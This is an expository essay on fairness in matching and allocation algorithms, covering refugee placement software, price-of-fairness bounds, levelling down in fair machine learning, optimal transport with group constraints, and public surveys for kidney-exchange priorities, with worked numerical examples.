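HIAS, an agency that has resettled refugees since the 1880s, became interested in matching algorithms in 2015. HIAS (2020) says that Alvin Roth, whose work on kidney exchange appeared earlier, introduced it to the researchers who built its software. They named the program Annie Moore, after the first immigrant to register at Ellis Island, and HIAS launched it in May 2018. A statistical model trained on past placements predicts how many members of each family would find work at each affiliate. An optimisation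 program then finds the placements with the highest predicted total employment within the capacity limits. Staff can override any suggestion.

Of 496 employable refugees whom HIAS resettled in 2017, 159 found work within 90 days. Samber's *New Software Does the Hard Work in Placing Refugees* reports a prediction that more than 200 would have done so if Annie had placed them.

At first, Annie optimised each weekly batch of families separately. Many families had their highest predicted employment at the same affiliate, so it filled up early, partly with families who would have done almost as well elsewhere. Ahani and colleagues therefore built a version that accounts for later arrivals. For each affiliate available to a family, it adds the family's predicted employment there to the most employment that simulated later arrivals could achieve with the remaining places. It then picks the affiliate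 with the highest sum. On HIAS records from 2014 to 2019, this method achieved over 98% of the highest total employment possible with hindsight, compared with about 90% for the batch-by-batch method. Both figures were calculated as if the model's predictions were correct.

### Resettlement in 2025 and 2026

The United States admitted 100,060 refugees in 2024 and 16,292 in the year to September 2026. All but five of the 16,292 came from South Africa, according to Walker's *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country* (2026). The Trump administration gives priority to Afrikaners, white South Africans who it says face persecution. The South African government denies this. The limit for the following year is 17,500, again mainly for Afrikaners, and the administration expects to spend about $500 million on resettling them, according to ABC News' *Trump administration tells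 Congress it will admit 17,500 white South African refugees* (2026). The resettlement agency HIAS, working with 29 affiliates, received 3,729 refugees and holders of special immigrant visas in fiscal year 2025, according to its report *When the System Shifts* (2026).

A placement algorithm can be fair only to refugees whom the government admits. The International Rescue Committee, another aid organisation, said in 2025 that more than 100,000 refugees had passed all their checks and were still waiting. When nearly everyone admitted comes from one country, a fairness rule has almost no groups to compare by country of origin, although it could still compare groups by age or level of education.

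Sudden changes in who arrives also make past records a poor guide to the value of a place at an affiliate. Bansak and colleagues found that even in a calmer period, between 2014 and 2015, one affiliate's share of cases with local ties rose by 55%. An agency that planned from the 2014 figures would have filled that affiliate too early. Their algorithm updates its estimate of how scarce each affiliate's places are during the year. It also lowers an affiliate's score when families there are already waiting for a caseworker. In tests on an American agency's records, it would have raised predicted employment and shortened the waits.

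Other countries use similar tools. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) describes GeoMatch, a Stanford program then in use or in development in several countries, and a related algorithm used in Switzerland. Caseworkers using GeoMatch make the final decision. Bansak and colleagues note that Swiss localities have at times suspended new placements because their reception facilities were overloaded.

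### What each group could get

Maximising average employment can send a whole group to the places where its members do worst. Freund and colleagues give an example with two localities that have 50 places each. Groups A and B also have 50 people each, with these chances of finding work:

| | Locality 1 | Locality 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each member of A | 90% | 70% |
| Each member of B | 20% | 10% |

Everyone is more likely to find work in locality 1. A place there raises the chance by 20 percentage points for a member of A but only 10 for a member of B, so the utilitarian rule gives all 50 places to A. The expected number of people who find work is then 45 from A and 5 from B. If B had the places instead, B's expected number would double to 10 and A's would fall to 35.

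One reason for agencies to care about such gaps is that an algorithm treating nationalities very differently may face a legal challenge under European data protection rules. A director at COA, the Dutch agency for asylum seekers, also called fairness "an absolute necessity".

Freund and colleagues let policymakers set a minimum average employment rate for each group, then maximise total employment subject to those minimums. They study three ways of setting them:

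- The random target is the average that a group would get if everyone had the same chance of each place. It ensures that the algorithm leaves no group worse off than random placement, which is close to what many countries did before.
- The proportionally optimised target reserves a share of each locality's places for each group, according to its size. The minimum is the best average that the group could reach with those places alone.
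- The maximin target is the highest average that every group can reach at once.

In the example, the targets have these effects:

| Target | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | B's places in locality 1 | Expected number employed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Random | 80% | 15% | 25 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Proportionally optimised | 80% | 15% | 25 | 47.5 | 5% |
| Maximin | 20% | 20% | 50 | 45 | 10% |

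The random and proportionally optimised targets coincide because the members of each group are identical. Suppose instead that half of B had a 10% chance of employment in locality 1 and 20% in locality 2. The random target for B would still be 15%, but the proportionally optimised target would rise to 20%, because each half could go to the locality where its chance of employment was higher.

Only the maximin target compares groups with each other. The other two compare a group's employment rate with the rate it could have had, so they allow a minimum of 15% for B alongside 80% for A. Even maximin cannot raise B's rate above 20%, because no location offers B's members a better chance of work.

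These targets are minimums, so if an agency knew all the arrivals in advance, the matching with the highest total that met them would be Pareto-efficient in predicted employment, even with the maximin target.

### Pricing places and group shortfalls

In practice, an agency must place each family before it knows who will come next. Freund and colleagues adapt bid-price control, a method that airlines use to decide whether to sell a seat now or keep it for a later customer. Each locality j has a price, μ_j, for using up one of its places. Each group g has an amplifier, λ_g, which gives its members' employment extra weight if the group would otherwise miss its target. A person from group g with a predicted chance w_j of finding work in locality j goes to the locality with the highest value of

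(1 + λ_g) · w_j − μ_j.

Suppose the price of a place is 0.20 in locality 1 and 0.05 in locality 2 (both prices are invented). The next two arrivals are Amir from group A and Bela from group B. Amir's chance of finding work is 0.6 in locality 1 and 0.5 in locality 2, while Bela's is 0.3 in locality 1 and 0.2 in locality 2. Group A has no amplifier.

| Person | Amplifier | Score for locality 1 | Score for locality 2 | Placement |
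|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 0 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 2 |
| Bela | 0 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 | 2 |
| Bela | 0.8 | 0.54 − 0.20 = 0.34 | 0.36 − 0.05 = 0.31 | 1 |

Locality 1 would raise either person's chance of work by 0.1, but the price of a place there is 0.15 higher. With an amplifier of 0.8, Bela's gain counts as 0.18, which exceeds the difference in price.

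The prices and amplifiers come from a standard optimisation technique, the Lagrangian. The algorithm starts with total employment and adds μ_j for each unused place in locality j and λ_g for each unit by which group g's total employment exceeds its minimum. It subtracts the same amounts for each place over capacity and each unit by which a group falls short. These adjustments are zero or positive for any matching that meets every capacity limit and group minimum, so the highest adjusted total is at least as high as the best total the agency could achieve. The algorithm simulates many possible years and chooses the prices and amplifiers that minimise the average of this upper bound. A locality with places to spare gets a price of zero, and a group that would easily exceed its minimum gets an amplifier of zero.

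An amplifier works like the class weight in the example of the two posts, except that the algorithm calculates the weight needed to reach a chosen floor. With the 100 people above, moving a place in locality 1 from A to B raises B's expected employment by 0.1 and lowers A's by 0.2. Reaching the random target therefore requires an amplifier of 1 for B, which makes each job for B count double.

This method works less well for small groups. Freund and colleagues prove that a group's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of its size, so the guarantee is weak for a group of five. An average over five people varies a lot by chance, and if one of them arrives after the best locality is full, the whole group's average drops.

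A more cautious version reserves some places in every locality. Before each placement, it estimates whether the person's group could still reach its target if all its later members got their best localities. If not, the person immediately gets their own best locality, regardless of that locality's price. This version's guarantee on the shortfall depends on the total number of arrivals, not on the size of the group.

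Neither version can fully guarantee the maximin target, because a single arrival from a group with very poor prospects lowers that target for everyone, and no algorithm can predict such an arrival. Freund and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can reliably come close to both the maximin target and the highest total that meets it, as calculated with hindsight.

### Experiments with American and Dutch records

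Freund and colleagues tested the algorithms on refugees and asylum seekers who arrived in 2016. The American data covered 1,175 cases at one large agency, with 27 localities and 26 countries of origin. Each country accounted for between 1 and 331 cases. The Dutch data covered 1,543 cases and 35 localities, and the researchers grouped people by age or by education. Employment meant a job within 90 days in the United States and within two years in the Netherlands. The researchers created 50 simulated years by drawing at random from the real arrivals.

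The table gives total predicted employment as a share of the most an agency could achieve with hindsight and no targets. The ranges cover the three kinds of target.

| Method | Netherlands, by age | Netherlands, by education | United States, by country of origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 46% | 46% | 67% |
| Prices only | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Prices and amplifiers | 96–98% | 98% | 98–99% |
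| Prices, amplifiers and reserves | 95–98% | 97–98% | 97–99% |
| Best with hindsight that meets the targets | 97–100% | 99–100% | 99–100% |

The fair algorithms therefore lose about 1–5% of the highest possible employment. Part of that loss comes from not knowing who will arrive, since an algorithm that uses only prices already loses 1–2% for this reason. The fairness targets add at most about 3 percentage points.

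In exchange, the worst-treated groups did much better. With prices only, the group furthest below its target averaged less than half of that target in several tests. With amplifiers, it reached at least 91% on average in the Dutch tests. In the American data, which included many tiny groups, the figure was at least 92% for the version with reserves.

Fairness reduces total employment only slightly here because localities that suit one group tend to suit the others almost as much. For example, one person might have a 70% chance of work in town A and 40% in town B, while someone from a different group has 68% and 39%. If the first person is placed in A and the second in B, swapping them lowers expected employment by only 0.01 jobs, but the first person's chance falls by 30 percentage points and the second's rises by 29.

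The largest loss came from applying the maximin target to Dutch age groups. Older people had worse job prospects in most localities, so raising their average required giving them more than their share of the places where they could find work.

All three targets take the model's predictions as given. If employers in a town used to turn away applicants from one country, the model will predict few jobs there for people from that country, and the target for that group will be lower. The method also assumes that each person belongs to one group. It cannot yet handle a family whose members are in different groups, or protect older women separately from older people and women in general.

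### Families that block places they cannot use

Freund and colleagues assume each case takes one place. Real families need different numbers of school places, beds and other services, so a family that does not fit can keep out one that does.

*Priority Blockers* (Ehlers and Yenmez, 2026) gives an example from Los Angeles, based on HIAS data. Los Angeles has room for three adults and three children. In order of priority, the applicants are a couple, a family with two adults and three children, and a parent with one child. After Los Angeles accepts the couple, it has room for one adult and three children. The family of five does not fit, but the parent and child do. If Los Angeles accepts them, the family of five has justified envy because it has higher priority. A strict ban on justified envy therefore keeps the parent and child out, even though rejecting them does not help the family of five.

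Ehlers and Yenmez call the large family a priority blocker. Such blocking cannot happen when each applicant takes up one identical place, because the next applicant then fits whenever any applicant does.

Under the greedy rule, each locality goes through its applicants in order of priority and accepts every family that still fits, even if it has skipped a family above. It may skip a family only if removing lower-priority families would not make enough room. Families apply to localities in their order of preference. Localities keep every application and reconsider all of them whenever a new one arrives, so a locality may accept a family it once rejected. A family that ends up with several offers takes the one it likes best.

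The greedy rule leaves no family worse off than any matching without justified envy in which every family finds its place acceptable. Suppose such a matching places a family in Los Angeles. Every higher-priority family that likes Los Angeles at least as much as its own place must also be there, or it would have justified envy, so Los Angeles has room for all of these families together. Under the greedy rule, no family ever applies to a locality it likes less than its place in that matching. The only higher-priority families that apply to Los Angeles are therefore ones that fit there alongside the first family, so there is still room for it.

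A similar argument applies to Knapsack Deferred Acceptance, an earlier mechanism for refugees that David Delacrétaz, Scott Duke Kominers and Alexander Teytelboym published in 2023. It protects priorities slightly less strictly because it ignores services that a family doesn't use when deciding whether that family fits.

### When families can gain by lying

The greedy rule is strategy-proof if every locality meets two conditions. Extra applicants must never cause a locality to accept a family it would otherwise have rejected, and must never reduce the number it accepts. When both conditions hold, no other strategy-proof mechanism Pareto-dominates the greedy rule. If a locality violates either condition, adding another locality with one place can create a market in which some family gains by lying.

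Los Angeles violates the condition on rejected families. If only the large family and the parent and child apply, it accepts the large family and has no room for the child. If the couple also applies, it displaces the large family, and the parent and child get in. A family in the position of the parent and child might therefore apply to a town it doesn't want, to displace another family that will then apply to Los Angeles and displace the large family there.

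An agency can restore strategy-proofness by giving smaller families higher priority if the only limit is the total number of people. With several services, this works only if the agency can order families so that each needs at least as much of every service as the one before. A couple and a parent with a child cannot be ordered this way, because the couple needs more places for adults and the other family needs more places for children.

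### Gains and envy with simulated preferences

Ehlers and Yenmez tested the greedy rule on 329 families and 20 localities from HIAS's 2017 records, with separate limits for children, adults and seniors. Localities gave priority to families with better job prospects. The records do not include families' preferences, so the researchers simulated them in four ways, with 100 random draws for each:

| What families want | Better off than under the earlier mechanism | Worse off | Strongly envy another family |
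|---|---|---|---|
| The same localities as everyone else | 33% | 0% | 83% |
| Localities that suit their individual tastes | 22% | 0% | 21% |
| Individual tastes and good job prospects | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| Shared tastes and good job prospects | 30% | 0% | 76% |

A family strongly envies another if it prefers that family's locality and has higher priority there, and the locality could not hold the other family alongside all the higher-priority families who want to be there. The earlier mechanism never causes strong envy. But under it, 48% of families preferred another locality that still had room for them, compared with 12% under the greedy rule. The greedy result can therefore still be Pareto-dominated, but fewer families could gain simply by moving to a locality with room.

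Both the gains and the envy were greatest when families wanted the same localities, because blockers were then more common. Strong envy means that many parents could point to a lower-priority family living where they had hoped to live, and a caseworker would have to explain that their family would not have fitted. The envious families did not necessarily lose anything compared with the earlier mechanism.

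When the total number of people was the only limit, 8–12% of families gained and 7–12% strongly envied another family. No locality met the conditions for strategy-proofness under these priorities. A limited search found lies that would benefit the liar in 4% of the simulated markets with three limits, and a full search might find more. The test also placed a whole year's families at once, whereas an agency sees only a week or two of arrivals at a time.

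### Jobs or preferences

Ehlers and Yenmez measure utility by families' preferences and use predicted jobs only to set priorities. Freund and colleagues, like Ahani and colleagues, measure utility by predicted jobs and leave preferences out. This choice can determine whether a matching counts as wasteful. Suppose one family has a 60% chance of work in town X and 50% in town Y but prefers Y, while another has the opposite chances and prefers X. An agency that maximises employment sends each family to the town it likes less. The matching is Pareto-dominated in terms of preferences because both families would rather swap, although swapping would lower their chances of work.

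Employment is a practical measure because agencies already record it and the probability of having a job is on the same scale for everyone, whereas people may report utility on different scales. It also matters because refugees in the United States have to support themselves soon after they arrive. But a job found within 90 days may be badly paid or short-lived, and the measure leaves out schools, health care and friends.

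It also gives no weight to people who will not work. A retired couple has predicted employment of about zero everywhere, so bid pricing sends them wherever the bid price is lowest. An amplifier does not change this, because any multiple of zero is zero. For families with members who can work, the result also depends on how employment is measured. Ahani and colleagues count the expected number of family members with jobs, which favours families with several adults who can work, while Freund and colleagues use the chance that at least one member finds a job.

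Families' preferences can reflect needs that the records miss, but agencies would have to collect these preferences, and families who have never seen the towns may know little about them. A policy can also place families in towns they prefer while lowering predicted employment. When Ehlers and Yenmez gave smaller families priority, with the total number of people as the only limit, the average family's placement rose from about its fifth choice to between its third and fourth, but predicted employment fell by 3.6%, and 6.5 fewer families of five or more people got a place.

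An agency can use different measures for different decisions. If a family's scores for two towns are almost equal after accounting for the expected employment other families would lose if it took a place there, letting the family choose would barely change expected employment. An agency could start by offering a choice in those cases, which would also give it its first real data on what refugees prefer.

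## General bounds, levelling down and who sets the weights

In the cases so far, the price of fairness ranged from zero to almost 100%, depending on the rule and the market. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) proved limits on this price for a wide range of problems in which several parties share scarce resources. They were motivated partly by air traffic control, where researchers had designed schedules that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays to US airlines. Most of these schedules were never used, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

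### Limits for maximin and Nash welfare

The limits assume that utilities are bounded and that the set of feasible utilities is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible results is also feasible. The set is convex if the organiser can use lotteries and counts expected utilities. The simplest version also assumes that every party could get the same maximum utility, here set to 1, if nobody else mattered.

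Bertsimas and colleagues study maximin with the leximin tie-break, and a rule called proportional fairness. The second rule chooses a result from which no change would make the parties' percentage gains and losses add up to more than zero. On a convex set, this is the same as maximising Nash welfare. With n parties, the price of fairness is at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin, and 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for Nash welfare.

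| Number of parties | Limit for maximin | Limit for Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

For every number of parties n, some problem reaches the maximin limit, but the Nash limit is exact only when n is a square number. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the exact Nash limits for other values of n, such as 6.7% for two parties and 46.7% for ten.

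The maximin limit has a short proof. Let φ be the highest utility that all parties can have at once, so the maximin total is at least nφ. Because the feasible set is convex, there are nonnegative weights that add up to 1 for which no feasible result has a weighted average utility above φ. Each party could get 1 if the others got nothing, so no weight is larger than φ. In any feasible result, the weighted average shortfall from 1 is at least 1 − φ. Since no weight is larger than φ, the unweighted shortfalls add up to at least (1 − φ)/φ, and the total utility is at most n + 1 − 1/φ. The maximin total is therefore at least a fraction nφ/(n + 1 − 1/φ) of the highest possible total. This fraction is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

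The loss is large when some parties need far more resources than others for the same gain. Suppose two parties share one unit of a resource. The first needs half a unit to reach a utility of 1, and the second needs the whole unit. The utilitarian rule gives each party half a unit, for a total utility of 1.5. Maximin gives each party a utility of 2/3, for a total of 1.33, which is 11.1% lower.

Bertsimas and colleagues show that such losses occur in realistic settings, using a communications network in which some users need one link and others need every link. The same structure can arise in a hostel with five rooms, where five single people each need one room and five large families each need all five. Suppose being housed is worth 1 to each household. The utilitarian rule houses the five single people. Under maximin, a lottery houses all five single people together with probability 1/6 and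 each family with probability 1/6. Expected total utility falls from 5 to 1.67, a loss of 66.7%, which is almost the limit for ten parties.

Under Nash welfare, the single people win half the time and each family wins a tenth of the time, so the expected total is 3, a loss of 40%. With three rooms, three single people and seven families, the loss is 46.7%, the largest possible for ten parties.

The loss can be even larger if the parties' maximum utilities differ. Bertsimas and colleagues then apply maximin to each party's utility as a share of its own maximum. Suppose one place is worth 100 to one person and 1 to each of nine others. Both rules give everyone a 10% chance, so the expected total is 10.9 instead of 100. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* confirms that the worst losses occur when one party's maximum is far above everyone else's. Rescaling all the maximums to 1 would hide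 this loss. Rescaling makes sense if utilities only express preferences, but not if they measure something like years of life.

### Why the limits may not describe a real market

Most matchings are indivisible, and without lotteries the feasible set is not convex. The loss of total utility can then approach 100% even with two parties. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, the organiser can give the whole resource to one party, for utilities of 1 and 0, or divide it, which leaves both with a very small utility. If that utility is 0.01, maximin and Nash welfare both divide the resource and lose 98% of the total. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would give each party an expected utility of 0.5 with no loss in total, but one party would still end up with nothing.

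The limits also depend on who counts as a party. For a district that applies maximin to 1,000 individual students, the limit is 99.6%, which rules out almost nothing. The limit is much lower when comparing two classes, but only if their maximum utilities are similar.

Even when the assumptions hold, the loss may be far below the limit. For maximin with unequal maximums, Bertsimas and colleagues multiply the share the rule is guaranteed to keep by the average maximum divided by the largest. In the example with two people and two posts, the maximums are 10 and 5, so the limit on the loss is 33%. Their version of maximin, with lotteries, loses 5%.

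Real markets may also lack the extreme differences in cost that produce the worst case. In the tests on kidney exchange and refugee records, for example, fairness typically reduced the total by only a few per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues mention that fairness does not reduce the total if the feasible utilities form a polymatroid, but they suspect this condition is too narrow to matter in practice. It is more useful for matching than they expected, because it holds in the simple housing model where every acceptable placement has the same value.

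The bounds are most useful as a warning that maximin can lose much more total utility than Nash welfare when there are many parties. An organiser should therefore check for people whose utility is unusually hard to raise. Estimating the loss in a particular market requires data from that market.

### Parity that helps nobody

Parity constraints, unlike leximin, can forbid changes that would help someone and harm nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that software for making automated decisions fairer often levels down, meaning it harms a better-off group without helping anyone else.

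They describe a program that predicts who will develop lung cancer and is worse at identifying Black patients at risk. Suppose it flags 60% of the Black patients who will develop cancer and 80% of the white patients who will. Its developers could flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain, raising the first figure to 70%. This also produces more false alarms, and beyond some point the developers may judge that flagging more people would do more harm than good. They could still close the gap by flagging fewer white patients, lowering the second figure to 70%. Doctors would then miss more cancers among white patients and find no more among Black patients. (The percentages are invented.)

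A requirement that groups have equal rates can be met at any shared rate, including zero. Developers usually choose the most accurate program that meets the requirement. Changing the program's least confident decisions reduces accuracy least, so the most accurate way to close a gap is usually to change such decisions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits narrowed the gaps between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's results. Developers may not notice this, because standard reports often show only the gap, not each group's rate. These tests alone do not prove that the losses were unnecessary, since lowering one group's rate may sometimes be the only way to raise another's.

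### Is equality worth having for its own sake?

The levelling-down objection is that a result cannot be better if it is better for nobody. A strict egalitarian rejects this because, if equality is good in itself, removing an inequality improves the result in at least one respect, whatever happens to people's welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of abolishing public housing. A strict egalitarian would see some good in this because nobody would have a public home that others lacked.

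Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can agree that abolishing public housing would increase equality but still call it a bad policy. They and their critics then disagree about whether the gain in equality counts for anything. If it does, a large enough gain could justify a small loss of welfare even when nobody directly benefits.

Levelling down can also have indirect benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare two American cases in which officials withdrew a service from everyone. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences while the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. The pool closures kept Black and white residents apart. The suspension of marriage licences was temporary and meant to help same-sex couples gain the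 right to marry. The two policies look the same if we compare only how many people in each group received the service.

Someone who defends a parity constraint in this way therefore needs to explain its future benefit. Mittelstadt and colleagues think developers of fair software rarely do. They also doubt that the argument suits medical screening, because detecting cancer in one patient does not usually prevent doctors from detecting it in another.

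Two other theories avoid levelling down because they depend on how well off people are, not on the gap between them. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, as Nash welfare does. They would prefer detection rates of 80% and 70% for two groups to 70% for both, since the second option makes one group worse off without helping the other.

Sufficientarians want everyone to reach an acceptable level. If 70% is acceptable, both options pass, and sufficientarians have no reason to lower the higher rate. The level is hard to choose because a low threshold permits large inequalities, while a high one may be impossible to meet and gives no guidance on who should fall short.

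### Minimum rates instead of equal rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that developers set a minimum rate for every group and then maximise accuracy. Lowering the rate of a group already above the minimum does not help meet this requirement, so there is a reason to do it only if it helps another group or improves accuracy. The floors for kidney patients and the employment targets for refugees are similar requirements in matching.

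They tested the idea on the Adult dataset, a standard set of American census records, where the unconstrained program gave women favourable decisions less often than men. As they raised the minimum, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Women could also get the same rate as under an ordinary parity constraint while men kept theirs, so some of the loss to men under that constraint was unnecessary in this test.

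For the same degree of equality, minimum rates typically reduced accuracy more than the ordinary constraint did, because they led to more favourable decisions. A screening programme can sometimes accommodate these by paying for more scans, but a school with 100 places cannot admit 120 students.

### When places are scarce

In *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) study fairness when the number of favourable decisions is fixed. If every place is already in use, one group can gain only if another loses. They prove that, in this case, raising the worst-off group as far as possible leads to equality.

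Suppose each extra place improves a group's result, and any place can go to any group. An organiser who wants to raise the lowest group result as far as possible will use every place, since a spare one could help the worst-off group. The organiser can then keep raising the minimum by moving places from better-off groups until all groups are equal. With 60 places for 100 applicants from class A and 50 from class B, the highest minimum acceptance rate is 40%, which gives A 40 places and B 20.

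In this setting, reducing A's share to help B is redistribution, not levelling down. Levelling down would mean leaving places empty to achieve equality. Accepting 30% of each class, for example, would also be equal but would leave 15 places unfilled.

The proof depends on places being transferable between groups, and in matching they often aren't. In the earlier example where 100 flats suited only one class, requiring equality left 50 of them empty and helped nobody. A shortage therefore justifies equal rates only to the extent that one group can use another's places.

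On six datasets, Goethals and colleagues measured how much requiring equality between groups lowers precision when the number of people selected stays constant. Precision is the share of selected people for whom a favourable decision was correct according to the data. Averaged over capacities from 1% to 100% of applicants, requiring equal selection rates lowered precision by 0.1 to 6.9 percentage points. Requiring equal selection rates among qualified people lowered it by at most 1.4 points.

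The loss of utility from equality depended heavily on capacity. In the census data, it was largest when there were few places, but in data on law students it was largest when there were many. Results at one capacity may therefore be misleading about another. The figures also depend on the data correctly recording who deserved a favourable decision, which is doubtful if past discrimination affected the records.

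Adding places can avoid some of the conflict. Suppose an organiser accepts 30% of all applicants, and the disadvantaged group makes up 20% of applicants. Even if nobody in that group has a place, the organiser can bring both groups to an acceptance rate of 37.5% by giving the disadvantaged group new places equal to 7.5% of all applicants. Nobody loses a place. Goethals and colleagues note that this is often politically easier than taking places from people who already expect them.

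### A parity target for pairs of groups

*Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues, 2026) applies a parity-type rule directly to matching. Optimal transport pairs two populations at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a pair might be the distance between a student's home and a school. It can also split a person between several partners, which works like a lottery.

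Their main example is a city where privileged students live near elite schools and underprivileged students live near the others. Minimising distance then produces segregated schools. A planner who wants about 60% of underprivileged students to attend elite schools could set these targets, as shares of all placements:

| | Other schools | Elite schools |
|---|---|---|
| Underprivileged students | 20% | 30% |
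| Privileged students | 28% | 22% |

The shares must add up to the size of each group on both sides, so the planner cannot meet the target by leaving students unplaced. Some parity constraints do allow this.

A small example with invented distances shows how much total travel can increase. Suppose each group has five students, each type of school has five places, and every student lives 1 km from the nearer type of school and 5 km from the other. Sending everyone to the nearer type gives a total of 10 km. To send three underprivileged students to elite schools, the planner must also send three privileged students the other way, which raises the total to 34 km.

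Whether this is wasteful depends on what students value. If they care only about distance, the matching is Pareto-dominated, because all six students would gain from swapping back. If underprivileged students prefer an elite school despite the journey, they gain from the target and privileged students bear part of the burden.

Bleistein and colleagues also offer a softer rule that adds a penalty for missing the target. The penalty is a number λ times the sum of the squared differences between the actual and target shares for each pair of groups. In the small example, with λ at 10, sending two students each way minimizes the average distance plus the penalty. (This ignores a smoothing term that they add to make the calculation easier.) The total distance falls to 26 km, and 40% of underprivileged students attend elite schools instead of 60%.

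In their simulations, raising the penalty moved the result smoothly from the lowest-cost matching to one that met the target exactly. They also trained a program to adjust the costs so that ordinary optimal transport would come close to the target. This method matched new people much faster, but in one of the two simulated cities its matchings had a higher cost than those from the penalty method at the same degree of fairness.

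A test with partly artificial dating-app data, where the target was for people's incomes to have no effect on the incomes of their matches, gave a similar trade-off. Neither this test nor the simulated cities shows how people would react, and real users could ignore matches they disliked. Bleistein and colleagues also say that their method does not determine the target, which they regard as a political and ethical decision.

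### Asking the public to set priorities

Someone has to choose the classes, and then the targets, floors or weights. In kidney exchange, a committee usually sets the weights, and outsiders may not know why it chose them. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried using public opinion instead in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, which characteristics should and should not affect a patient's priority. The three most popular categories were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health unrelated to kidney disease. General health had 44 mentions, while the next category, whether the patient had dependants, had 18. Most participants did not consider race an acceptable factor.

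The researchers then turned each of the three categories into a choice between two descriptions, which gave eight patient profiles. A new group of 289 people compared all 28 possible pairs and decided each time which patient should get the only available kidney. This produced 8,092 decisions. The drinking habits in the table are from before the patient's diagnosis:

| Age | Alcohol | Other health | How often chosen | Score |
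|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
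| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The scores come from the Bradley–Terry model. If two profiles have scores p and q, the model predicts that people will choose the first with probability p/(p + q). For the top two profiles, this gives the first an 81% chance of being chosen over the second.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the matching with the highest total score from all the matchings that reach that number. The price of fairness in any single matching is therefore zero if every transplant counts equally.

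The scores still had a large effect on individual patients. In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of patients with each profile. The new one matched about the same share overall, but matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom profile. Almost all the change was among pairs that were already hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. Patients who were easy to match usually got a kidney whatever their profile.

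Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order barely changed the results. This is reassuring for a tie-breaking rule, but the sizes of the weights would matter if a programme also used them to decide whether to give up transplants.

### What such a survey can and cannot settle

The scores measure how consistently people chose one patient over another, not how much more they thought that patient's life mattered. If everyone thought a younger patient had a slightly stronger claim, the younger patient would win every comparison and get a far higher score. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the top profile's score is more than four times the second's, but that this does not make saving such a patient four times as important.

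Participants also had to choose one patient each time, so the survey could not show how many would have preferred a lottery because they thought both patients had an equal claim. It also could not show the reasons for their choices. Some may have favoured the 30-year-old because a young patient might live longer with the kidney, and others because a 70-year-old had already had a long life. Only the first reason would support using medical forecasts instead of age.

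The descriptions were too simple for an actual policy. They used only two ages, so they cannot show how people would compare patients aged 50 and 60, and opinions about drinking may not apply to other behaviour. The participants were paid online workers who had read only a short explanation, and a survey of patients, donors or doctors might give different answers. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept.

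A more basic objection is that popular priorities can be unfair. Participants mostly rejected race as a criterion, but the method would have included it if enough of them had approved. People may also disagree about whether heavy drinking, which can be a symptom of addiction, should lower a patient's priority. Any legal or ethical limits on the criteria would have to come from outside the survey.

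The public did not fully control the choice of classes either. The researchers removed characteristics that the algorithm already took into account, such as medical compatibility, and chose the examples for each remaining category. Highly sensitised patients therefore did not appear as a separate group.

Freedman and colleagues also did not ask survey participants whether one high-priority patient should get a kidney if two others would then go without, and they considered it inappropriate to use the scores for such decisions. A programme that wanted public guidance on the price of fairness would have to ask about that choice directly, ideally showing people how many patients in each class would gain or lose under each option.
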